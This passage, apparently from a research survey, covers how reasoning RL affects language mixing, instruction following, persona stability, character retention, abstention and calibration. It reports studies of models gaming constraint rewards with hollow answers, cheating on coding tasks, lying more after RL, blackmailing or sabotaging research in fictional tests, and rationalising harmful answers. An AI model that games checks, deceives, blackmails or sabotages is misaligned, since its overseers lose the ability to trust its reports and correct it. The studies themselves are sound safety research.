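| Model | Problems with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese (%) |
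|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |

The last column leaves out formulas and other language-neutral text.

R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest this could be because they always took the most probable next token when sampling. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero switched rarely but wrote more than twice as large a share of its text in the other language. DeepSeek's reward falls as that share rises, regardless of the number of switches, so R1 could earn nearly the full reward while inserting many short English phrases.

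The study identifies reasoning RL as the stage that causes language mixing. Its comparison of finished models is weak evidence, because two of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no RL of their own, also switched languages on 21.2% and 23.6% of the Chinese problems. Checkpoints of a small model called Tina provide better evidence. Mixing increased steadily over its RL run. Within groups of attempts at the same problem, mixed-language answers were right more often than single-language ones, so GRPO reinforced them.

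To test whether language mixing itself helps, the team blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model had apparently learned to switch to English, which helped on many problems, and kept switching where Chinese would have worked better.

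Later models still mix languages, though some do so less. QwQ-32B switched languages on far fewer problems than its preview version, possibly because Alibaba added a language constraint. Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined more than 80,000 reasoning traces for *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* and found that switches that preserved the meaning were associated with correct answers, while very frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. Frequent switching could be a symptom of difficulty, since Li, Xin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language entirely when it got stuck.

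### When English replaces the language of the question

In smaller models, RL can replace the original language almost completely. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a before-and-after test of this. The experimenters translated a set of grade-school mathematics problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained three instruction-tuned models on each version using GRPO. They then measured what share of each model's words were in the language of the question. Five of the 15 runs show the range of results:

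| Model and language | Words in that language, before → after (%) | Accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.0 → 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 82.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 98.8 → 99.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 87.2 → 8.3 | 36.6 → 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 | 6.6 → 46.5 |

In seven of the 15 runs, the share fell by more than 75 points, and in the other eight it fell by at most about 10. OLMo 2, which was pretrained mostly on English, abandoned all five languages. The other two models kept Chinese and Japanese but were less predictable in Thai and Ukrainian.

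A self-reinforcing process would explain the sharp divide. When the model happens to reason in English and gets the right answer, GRPO makes English more likely, so the next group of attempts contains more English to reinforce. In Llama's Ukrainian run, most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply.

Training on harder problems can make a model drift away from a language it would otherwise keep using. After 2,000 steps on the original Korean problems, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still Korean. When the training mix also included harder mathematics, 14.5% were Korean, and accuracy on competition-style problems was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without the harder mathematics.

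The language switch also spread to questions outside mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model trained only on the easier problems used 71.6% Korean words, while the one trained on the harder mix used 23.4%. A language-consistency reward largely prevented the switch in Llama's Ukrainian run but reduced the gain in accuracy. Keeping a model in one language is therefore likely to sacrifice more accuracy when it reasons much better in another.

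### Following instructions after reasoning training

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as to avoid commas, keep to a word limit or end with an exact phrase. A program checks the instructions, and a response passes only if it follows all of them. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.7% of the time.

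The team also trained four base models using SFT and RL. The SFT data consisted of about 18,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. The RL runs rewarded correct answers, and one version added a reward of 0.1 for using the thinking tags.

| Starting model | Before (%) | SFT (%) | SFT, then RL (%) | RL only (%) | RL only, with tag reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
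| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both SFT and RL make models worse at following instructions, but the figures support this more clearly for SFT. Adding RL after SFT changed the result by at most three prompts out of 420. RL alone lowered the scores of all four models, but only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would produce. All four were base models that already followed few of the instructions, so their scores had little room to fall.

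DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of whether instruction following survives RL because it started from a higher level. Its IF-Eval score changed by only about two prompts across the first RL stage. R1-Zero scored much lower, but it had no instruction training before RL, so its score isn't evidence of erosion. However, RL on mathematics made Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3 model worse at following instructions.

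Longer reasoning may explain some of the losses. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model while limiting response length. The MathIF score rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. The 1,000-token limit also reduced average mathematics accuracy from 36.1% to 28.7%. The changes in MathIF score amount to 8 and 12 prompts, so the trend is only suggestive.

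### Thinking can distract a model without any retraining

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions without any change to its weights. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when asked to reason step by step before answering. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some requests, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

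They also found that R1 scored lower than V3, at 83.3% compared with 85.2%. This small gap is weak evidence about the effect of RL, partly because R1 usually thinks before it answers and V3 does not. The thinking itself can cause part of any gap between a reasoning model and a chat model.

Reminding the model of the instructions recovers some of the loss. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the thinking section, Qwen3-32B followed many that it had ignored. Its MathIF score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its math accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

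*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop in instruction following. It says s1.1-32B scored 47% lower on IFEval than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model it was trained from, but its results table lists 77.3 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 37.3 for s1.1-32B, which is a 52% drop. RL did not cause the drop, because s1.1-32B learned to reason by imitating written examples. OpenThinker-32B, which was trained from the same chat model and also by imitation, scored 54.2.

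Distraction during thinking explains only part of s1.1-32B's drop. Skipping the thinking section raised its score to 42.3, and replacing that section with a short summary raised it to 54.2, still 23 points below the original chat model. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how imitation training changed the weights. Zhao, Sui and colleagues could not run an equivalent comparison for RL because the developers had not released the intermediate checkpoints.

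### Rewarding obedience can make answers worse

Developers can keep instruction following from declining by rewarding it directly, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. But a program that checks for a word limit or a required phrase does not check whether the response answers the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences of this gap.

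One study used IFBench, which attaches checkable constraints to ordinary requests, and had a language model rate how well each response answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00.

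RL on such constraints makes this problem worse. The team trained three models, two of them in versions with and without thinking sections, on about 95,000 prompts. Averaged over the five versions, the share of prompts whose constraints the model satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before RL, so the decline did not come only from sacrificing content to meet difficult constraints.

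The released Olmo 3 models show the same pattern. In all three pairs of checkpoints the team compared, the RL version satisfied more constraints than the preference-trained version before it but gave worse answers. This may help explain why the 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell during RL while its IFEval score rose. But Olmo's RL included many other tasks, so the comparison cannot establish that the instruction reward caused the pattern.

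Yoon and colleagues explain the failure using Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right measures whether the response meets the constraint. The second measures how plausible the response is given the request alone. The program's reward covers only the first factor.

Rewarding the second factor directly fails in a different way. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to produce long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

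The team's remedy, CALIF, rewards plausibility only within a range. Before RL, the model writes one response with the constraint and one without. The plausibility of these two responses, judged against the request alone, sets the lower and upper limits. During RL, a response within the range that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus. A response below the range gets only the usual reward, and one above it gets no reward. With this method, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. Keeping the answers useful meant losing more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

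In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05) kept quality at its original level but raised constraint satisfaction by only 0.8 points. CALIF raised it by 6.6 points at about the same quality.

### Does it matter what the answer check ignores?

RL preserves habits that the answer check depends on, such as boxed answers and thinking tags, because they earn reward. Habits that the check doesn't depend on erode in some cases but not others. R1's instruction following stayed level and Llama kept its Chinese, but Llama lost its Ukrainian and the quality of answers to constrained requests fell.

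For a habit that the reward does not measure, it matters more whether dropping the habit earns the model more reward. In the 15 language runs, the models that switched to English all gained at least 17.1 points of accuracy, while those that kept their language gained at most 16.3. In the instruction experiments, answers with less content had a similar advantage because they had fewer chances to break a rule. Constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for the models to satisfy before RL, produced the largest gains in compliance, the largest losses in quality and much shorter responses.

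Even a habit with no obvious effect on reward can change during RL. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, whose programs contain a short description between quotation marks. The model used both single and double marks at the start of RL and then settled on one kind, although the choice doesn't affect what the program computes. That kind may have happened to appear more often in good solutions, or chance successes early in training may have tipped the balance. A single run isn't enough to tell which.

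## Identity, persona and character

A model can keep its name while its character changes. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to be nonchalant and had it write its own biography. It still called itself Llama, but said the name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Three separate behaviors each need their own test: the name and maker a model states, the role it adopts when a prompt asks for one, and the character its developer trained in.

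The best controlled evidence is on role-play, where a short run of reasoning RL made a model slightly worse at staying in character. In the few studies that trained character traits into a model and then ran RL, some traits persisted and others faded. There seems to be no published test comparing a model's stated identity before and after reasoning RL.

### The name and maker a model states

Many finished models name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 of them (26.8%) named a company that had not developed them. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. Some models named more than one company, depending on the prompt, so 26.8% is not the error rate an ordinary user would see. The developers of these 11 models include Baidu, ByteDance, Mistral and the Allen Institute.

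Reasoning RL cannot be the only cause of identity confusion, because the problem is older than most reasoning models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), which appeared before DeepSeek released R1, lists six kinds. Models gave the wrong name or creator, and they also sent users to another company's documentation or claimed another model's abilities. Text written by other companies' models is a more likely cause. Developers often use it for fine-tuning, and it is also common on the web.

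Rewarding correct answers should have little direct effect on what a model says its name is, but it could still change this indirectly, especially if the model, like Olmo 3, had little training on its name. Anyone could test this by asking the Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after RL who made them.

Distilled models can't replace that test, because a distilled Qwen or Llama model that introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1 learned to do so by imitation, not RL. The stock refusal that Naseh and colleagues found in both R1 and a distilled model probably spread the same way. Imitation could also explain why models from StepFun and Arcee named DeepSeek in the *Just Ask* tests, although a model built directly on DeepSeek's weights might do the same.

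### Playing a role after reasoning RL

A prompt that assigns a role, such as a carpenter or a physics professor, can change how accurately a model solves problems as well as how it talks. Oh and colleagues measured the two effects separately. For accuracy, they divided a model's score under its worst persona by its score under its best:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p}$$

Here $a_p$ is the accuracy under persona $p$, and PSS is the persona stability score. A model that solves 40% of the problems as a kindergartener and 50% as a mathematician scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the persona doesn't affect accuracy.

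The role-play evaluation used PersonaGym, a benchmark in which judge models rate answers from 1 to 5 on five aspects of playing a role. The most relevant here is persona consistency, which is whether the model keeps its assigned identity when questioned about it. Another, linguistic habits, covers tone, jargon and manner of speaking.

The PerMix-RLVR paper compares several copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One copy was trained with SFT on the dataset's worked solutions. Another was trained with GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem and a reward only for the right answer. A third used the paper's own method, PerMix-RLVR, which adds to ordinary RLVR a system prompt that assigns the model a persona drawn at random from a pool before each problem. The reward still ignores whether the model adopts the persona. The paper also tests SFT with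 personas, using either the original solutions or versions that GPT-5-mini rewrote in character. None of the 16 test personas appeared in training.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 stability (PSS) | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.5 | 42.5 | 0.619 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 34.6 | 0.805 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
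| SFT with personas, original solutions | 75.2 | 34.2 | 0.880 | 2.88 | 2.41 |
| SFT with personas, rewritten solutions | 78.7 | 37.4 | 0.591 | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| RLVR | 86.1 | 46.8 | 0.675 | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 86.4 | 47.1 | 0.818 | 3.41 | 2.44 |

RLVR lowered persona consistency by 0.13 points, or about 4%, which is a very small difference for a test of this size. The published scores all fit multiples of 1/32, as they would if two judges each rated all 16 personas once. If so, the total loss is four points across 32 ratings, which could result from one judge scoring four personas one point lower. Oh and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

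Linguistic habits fell more, by about ten rating points. The other three aspects improved, including whether the model chose actions that suited the persona, so the average of all five rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. RL may have made the model's voice less distinctive more than it weakened its understanding of the role. This would fit the style formula described earlier, in which RL favors whichever writing style most often leads to the right answer.

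SFT reduced consistency much more than RLVR did, but it also made the model worse at the mathematics it was trained on. The drop in consistency also depended on which solutions the model imitated. When Oh and colleagues trained further copies on solutions written by larger models, consistency was 3.12 after imitating Qwen3-32B, slightly above the RLVR result, but only 2.72 after imitating a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that GSM8K's own solutions are poor material for preserving role-play, not that imitation always harms it more than RL does.

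### What mixing in personas changes

Training with personas makes accuracy more stable for a reason that Oh and colleagues prove. If the model starts with accuracy $\mu$ under some persona, and that persona is part of the training, its accuracy under the ideal result of training is

$$\alpha(\mu) = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

Weak personas gain proportionally more than strong ones. At β = 0.5, a persona that starts at 40% rises to about 83%, and one that starts at 60% rises to about 92%, so the ratio between them goes from 0.67 to 0.91. Ordinary RLVR trains only on the model's default way of answering, so the proof does not cover a persona that first appears at test time.

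On MATH500, PerMix-RLVR raised accuracy under the worst persona from 28.6% to 41.0%, while ordinary RLVR raised it to 34.0%. SFT achieved a higher score than RLVR for stability across personas, but mainly by lowering accuracy under the best persona from 46.0% to 37.2%. On easy programming problems, ordinary RLVR slightly reduced the model's stability score, from 0.741 to 0.721.

The proof doesn't explain why PerMix-RLVR raised persona consistency above the starting model's level. A reward that ignores tone should favor an in-character style only if that style helps the model solve more problems, and a kindergartener's style probably doesn't. Some of the gain may be chance. Oh and colleagues report an 11.4% improvement in role-play over the RLVR model. The improvement over the starting model is about 7%, or seven rating points under the same interpretation as before. SFT on solutions rewritten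 in character also raised consistency, to 3.31, but reduced accuracy on both sets of problems.

It is unclear how far the loss from ordinary RLVR generalizes. Oh and colleagues trained only one model, for a single pass through easy problems, with answers of at most 512 tokens. They updated small added sets of weights, known as adapters, and kept the original weights frozen in a compressed format. A long run that teaches extended reasoning could change a model's voice much more.

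Their comparison of released models supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B each played a kindergartener solving mathematics problems, a judge found Llama more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen more childlike in 33.0%. Qwen3-32B has had reasoning RL and the Llama model has not, but the two also differ in size, pretraining and other development choices.

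### Character that resists prompts

Character training is meant to give a model lasting traits and values, often based on a written statement called a constitution. Several studies describe the results as robust or persistent, but the meaning of these words differs between studies.

Maiya and colleagues tested how well trained-in personas resist prompts. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or deliberately malicious, and trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters on each. They first used DPO to train the model to prefer a larger model's in-character answers over its own default answers. They then used SFT on 12,000 texts in which the model described its new character or talked with itself.

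The trained models usually stayed in character when told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then predicted the persona from the second reply. It scored 0.66 to 0.84 out of 1 for models that had completed only the first stage of training, and 0.86 to 0.95 for models that had completed both.

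This shows that the character did not depend on a friendly prompt. Maiya and colleagues ran no RL afterwards, so they did not test whether the character would survive more training, which, unlike a prompt, changes the weights.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used RL to teach beneficial traits directly. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks that persist under adversarial pressure. Adversarial pressure is a different test from thousands of steps of RL on mathematics after the traits are in place.

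### Character training followed by RL

Anthropic has tested whether character survives later RL, but the RL rewarded harmless behavior rather than correct answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Before any RL, this training cut the blackmail rate in a fictional test scenario from 65% to 19%.

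To test whether such gains last, researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT, while the other three were also trained on constitution documents, each with a different set of SFT examples. All four then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout RL.

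The team chose harmlessness environments because these seemed most likely to reduce misbehavior, and even the version without constitution training improved. The experiment therefore shows that RL toward good behavior does not erase the advantage from constitution training. It does not show what happens when the reward is unrelated to character, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

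Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence that the good behavior survives the rest of training, because the company uses RL as well as documents and SFT to align its released models. The behavior could have survived or been retrained along the way.

A model can also behave well on one test but badly in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. More generally, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Such a trait can appear to have eroded when it is tested in a setting where it was never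 present.

A model's behavior can also depend on the name it is given. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often in a fictional scenario that gave the AI a name other than Claude. Claude models also give different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Opus 4.5. If later training weakened the link between a model and its name, it might also weaken the character associated with that name, but none of these experiments tested this.

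Studies give mixed results on whether good behavior survives later training that does not reward it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied reasoning RL, with no safety training, after training on documents about AI behavior. The documents' effects lasted mainly on questions that resembled them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) further trained two aligned versions of Qwen3-32B on harmless reasoning text. Misaligned behavior rose back toward the base model's level in both, though this was a single run and apparently used SFT rather than RL. In contrast, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming degraded only slightly under later RL for capabilities.

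### Why one preference faded and another stayed

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the most detailed test of character under later RL, taught a model two arbitrary preferences and found that one lasted better than the other. The study started with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses, and favor America. The original model rarely showed the cheese or America preference, so any change in either was easy to detect.

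The model was taught the constitution through synthetic documents, then SFT, then 60 steps of RL in which a judge model rewarded it for following the rules. By the end, it almost always chose a listed cheese over an unlisted one and an American company over a foreign one. Further RL then rewarded it for breaking one of the other rules, by answering disguised harmful requests in one case and cheating on coding tasks in the other.

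The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often eroded, even in runs whose reward did not oppose the constitution and even when part of the reward still came from following it. Both preferences were nearly universal before reinforcement learning and came from the same stages of training, so neither their initial strength nor the training method explains the difference. The difference may be because favoring a country conflicts with the original model's broader habit of even-handedness, which further training could bring back, while few of its other habits relate to cheese. Khursheed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

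Honesty also eroded during RL. On a test of whether models state things they do not believe, lying fell after training on the documents and SFT, but returned almost to its original rate during the RL that rewarded following the constitution. In one version of the model, lying rose after RL on the coding tasks that allowed cheating. RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also raised it, which suggests that rewarding working code can be enough to weaken honesty.

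The later RL eroded the rules it directly opposed, but not on every kind of task. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b after the same RL. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. A model trained without the rule against harm learned the behavior just as slowly, so the rule itself did not cause the delay. After the coding RL, the character-trained models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but on written tasks unlike the training tasks they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

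The character-trained models also seemed to retain their rules after they stopped following them. In 92% of their harmful answers to disguised requests, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because the item was "just a small weapon". The figure for gpt-oss-20b was 34%. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals. These arguments resemble the self-jailbreaking described earlier, but here RL directly rewarded the harmful answers.

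Explaining the rules did not make them last longer. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the reasons for good behavior generalizes better than training on the behavior alone, so Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions with the same rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third started from America's interests and derived the other rules from them. The rules lasted about equally well in all three models. But the comparison used only one character-training run per constitution, all on the same 20-billion-parameter model, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason to be honest. A better-argued constitution might still protect a model's character.

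## Admitting ignorance and stating confidence

Reasoning training usually makes a model less likely to admit that it can't answer a question. In the best-known comparison, most of the decline came from imitating reasoning traces, and reasoning RL accounted for only a point or two. A study of RL on competition mathematics found a much larger decline. After RL, models also tend to report high confidence whether they are right or wrong.

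### Why a guess pays at least as well as "I don't know"

Abstaining can directly lower a model's reward, unlike keeping its name or character. Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and picks one of 365 days at random. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the guess has an expected reward of 1/365, while "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who compete on benchmarks also have a reason to prefer models that guess.

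This calculation applies to problems that have an answer. On an unanswerable problem, every attempt earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it. If the model abstains less often on unanswerable problems after training, it must have learned this from the answerable ones.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack a necessary detail. For example, one question gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A small Llama model judged whether each final answer abstained, however it was worded, and matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

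| Starting model | Later training | Abstention, before → after (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Imitation (DeepSeek's distilled model) | 66 → 46 | 78 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 71 → 43 | 75 → 80 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | RL | 67 → 66 | 79 → 79 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | RL | 53 → 51 | 74 → 75 |

The study's main result is that reasoning fine-tuning reduces abstention by 24% on average. That figure averages the drops in the first two rows, 20 and 28 percentage points, so it measures the effect of imitation rather than RL.

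Public checkpoints from each stage of Tülu 3's training isolate the effect of its RL, which used mathematics problems and checkable instructions. This RL lowered abstention by one or two points, after preference training had raised it by ten. But accuracy barely changed either, so abstention may have survived because this RL changed the model little overall. The small changes in harm refusal that Cho and colleagues measured may have the same explanation.

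Longer thinking did not help s1.1 abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised its thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The thinking sections often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognize a problem as unsolvable and still fail to abstain. This resembles the self-jailbreaking described earlier.

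### A larger loss from RL on mathematics

For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% after. The rate fell for all four models on all three test sets, and no model ended above 2% on the team's own unanswerable problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that models with stronger RL attempted far more factual questions.

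This loss may be so much larger than Tülu's because the training was all mathematics and because the test counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as abstaining. A model that explained in its own words that a number was missing would have failed here but passed on AbstentionBench. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would show how much the scoring rule matters.

### Mixing in unanswerable problems

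Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by altering solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. Two of the authors checked a sample and found that about 87% of the alterations were sound. The model received a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to the unanswerable problems and still received 0 for that answer on solvable ones.

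| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems, ordinary RL → 10% mix (%) | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | AMC 2023 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

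The paper describes this as restoring refusal, but the added problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate to 85%, far above its original 30%. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mix. When they made up 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The factual results also don't show whether the models learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. All the tests with answerable questions are in mathematics. The factual test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100% on it.

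### Penalizing wrong answers

A developer can also make guessing unprofitable by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs λ and the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected reward of

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

Answering has a higher expected score than the 0 for "I don't know" only when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

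In practice, models don't apply this rule problem by problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, it abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before RL. Training the model to say "I don't know" on hard problems evidently made it say so on easy ones too.

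A penalty 25% above break-even worked somewhat better. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. It still answered 94% overall, because its accuracy improved during training until answering again earned more reward on average than abstaining.

### Calibration before and after RL

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct 80% of the time. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence and computes

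$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, while a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.30.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested it on six other datasets.

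| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RL, correct answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RL, with a confidence reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

After ordinary RL, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, which is 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. We would expect this from a model that reports almost 100% confidence in every answer. The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 93% by the same calculation. Calibration improved on HotpotQA only because more answers became correct, and it worsened on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

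Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as an assistant. When the model had to state its confidence, RL on mathematics raised its accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.435 to 0.372. But its confidence became less informative, as the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

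They argue that RL makes overconfidence worse, based mainly on confidence calculated from token probabilities. Average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the published formula, this measure is one part of ECE and cannot be larger than it, yet it exceeds the ECE of 0.248 for the same answers. They must have calculated it differently, so it is weaker evidence than the rise in average confidence.

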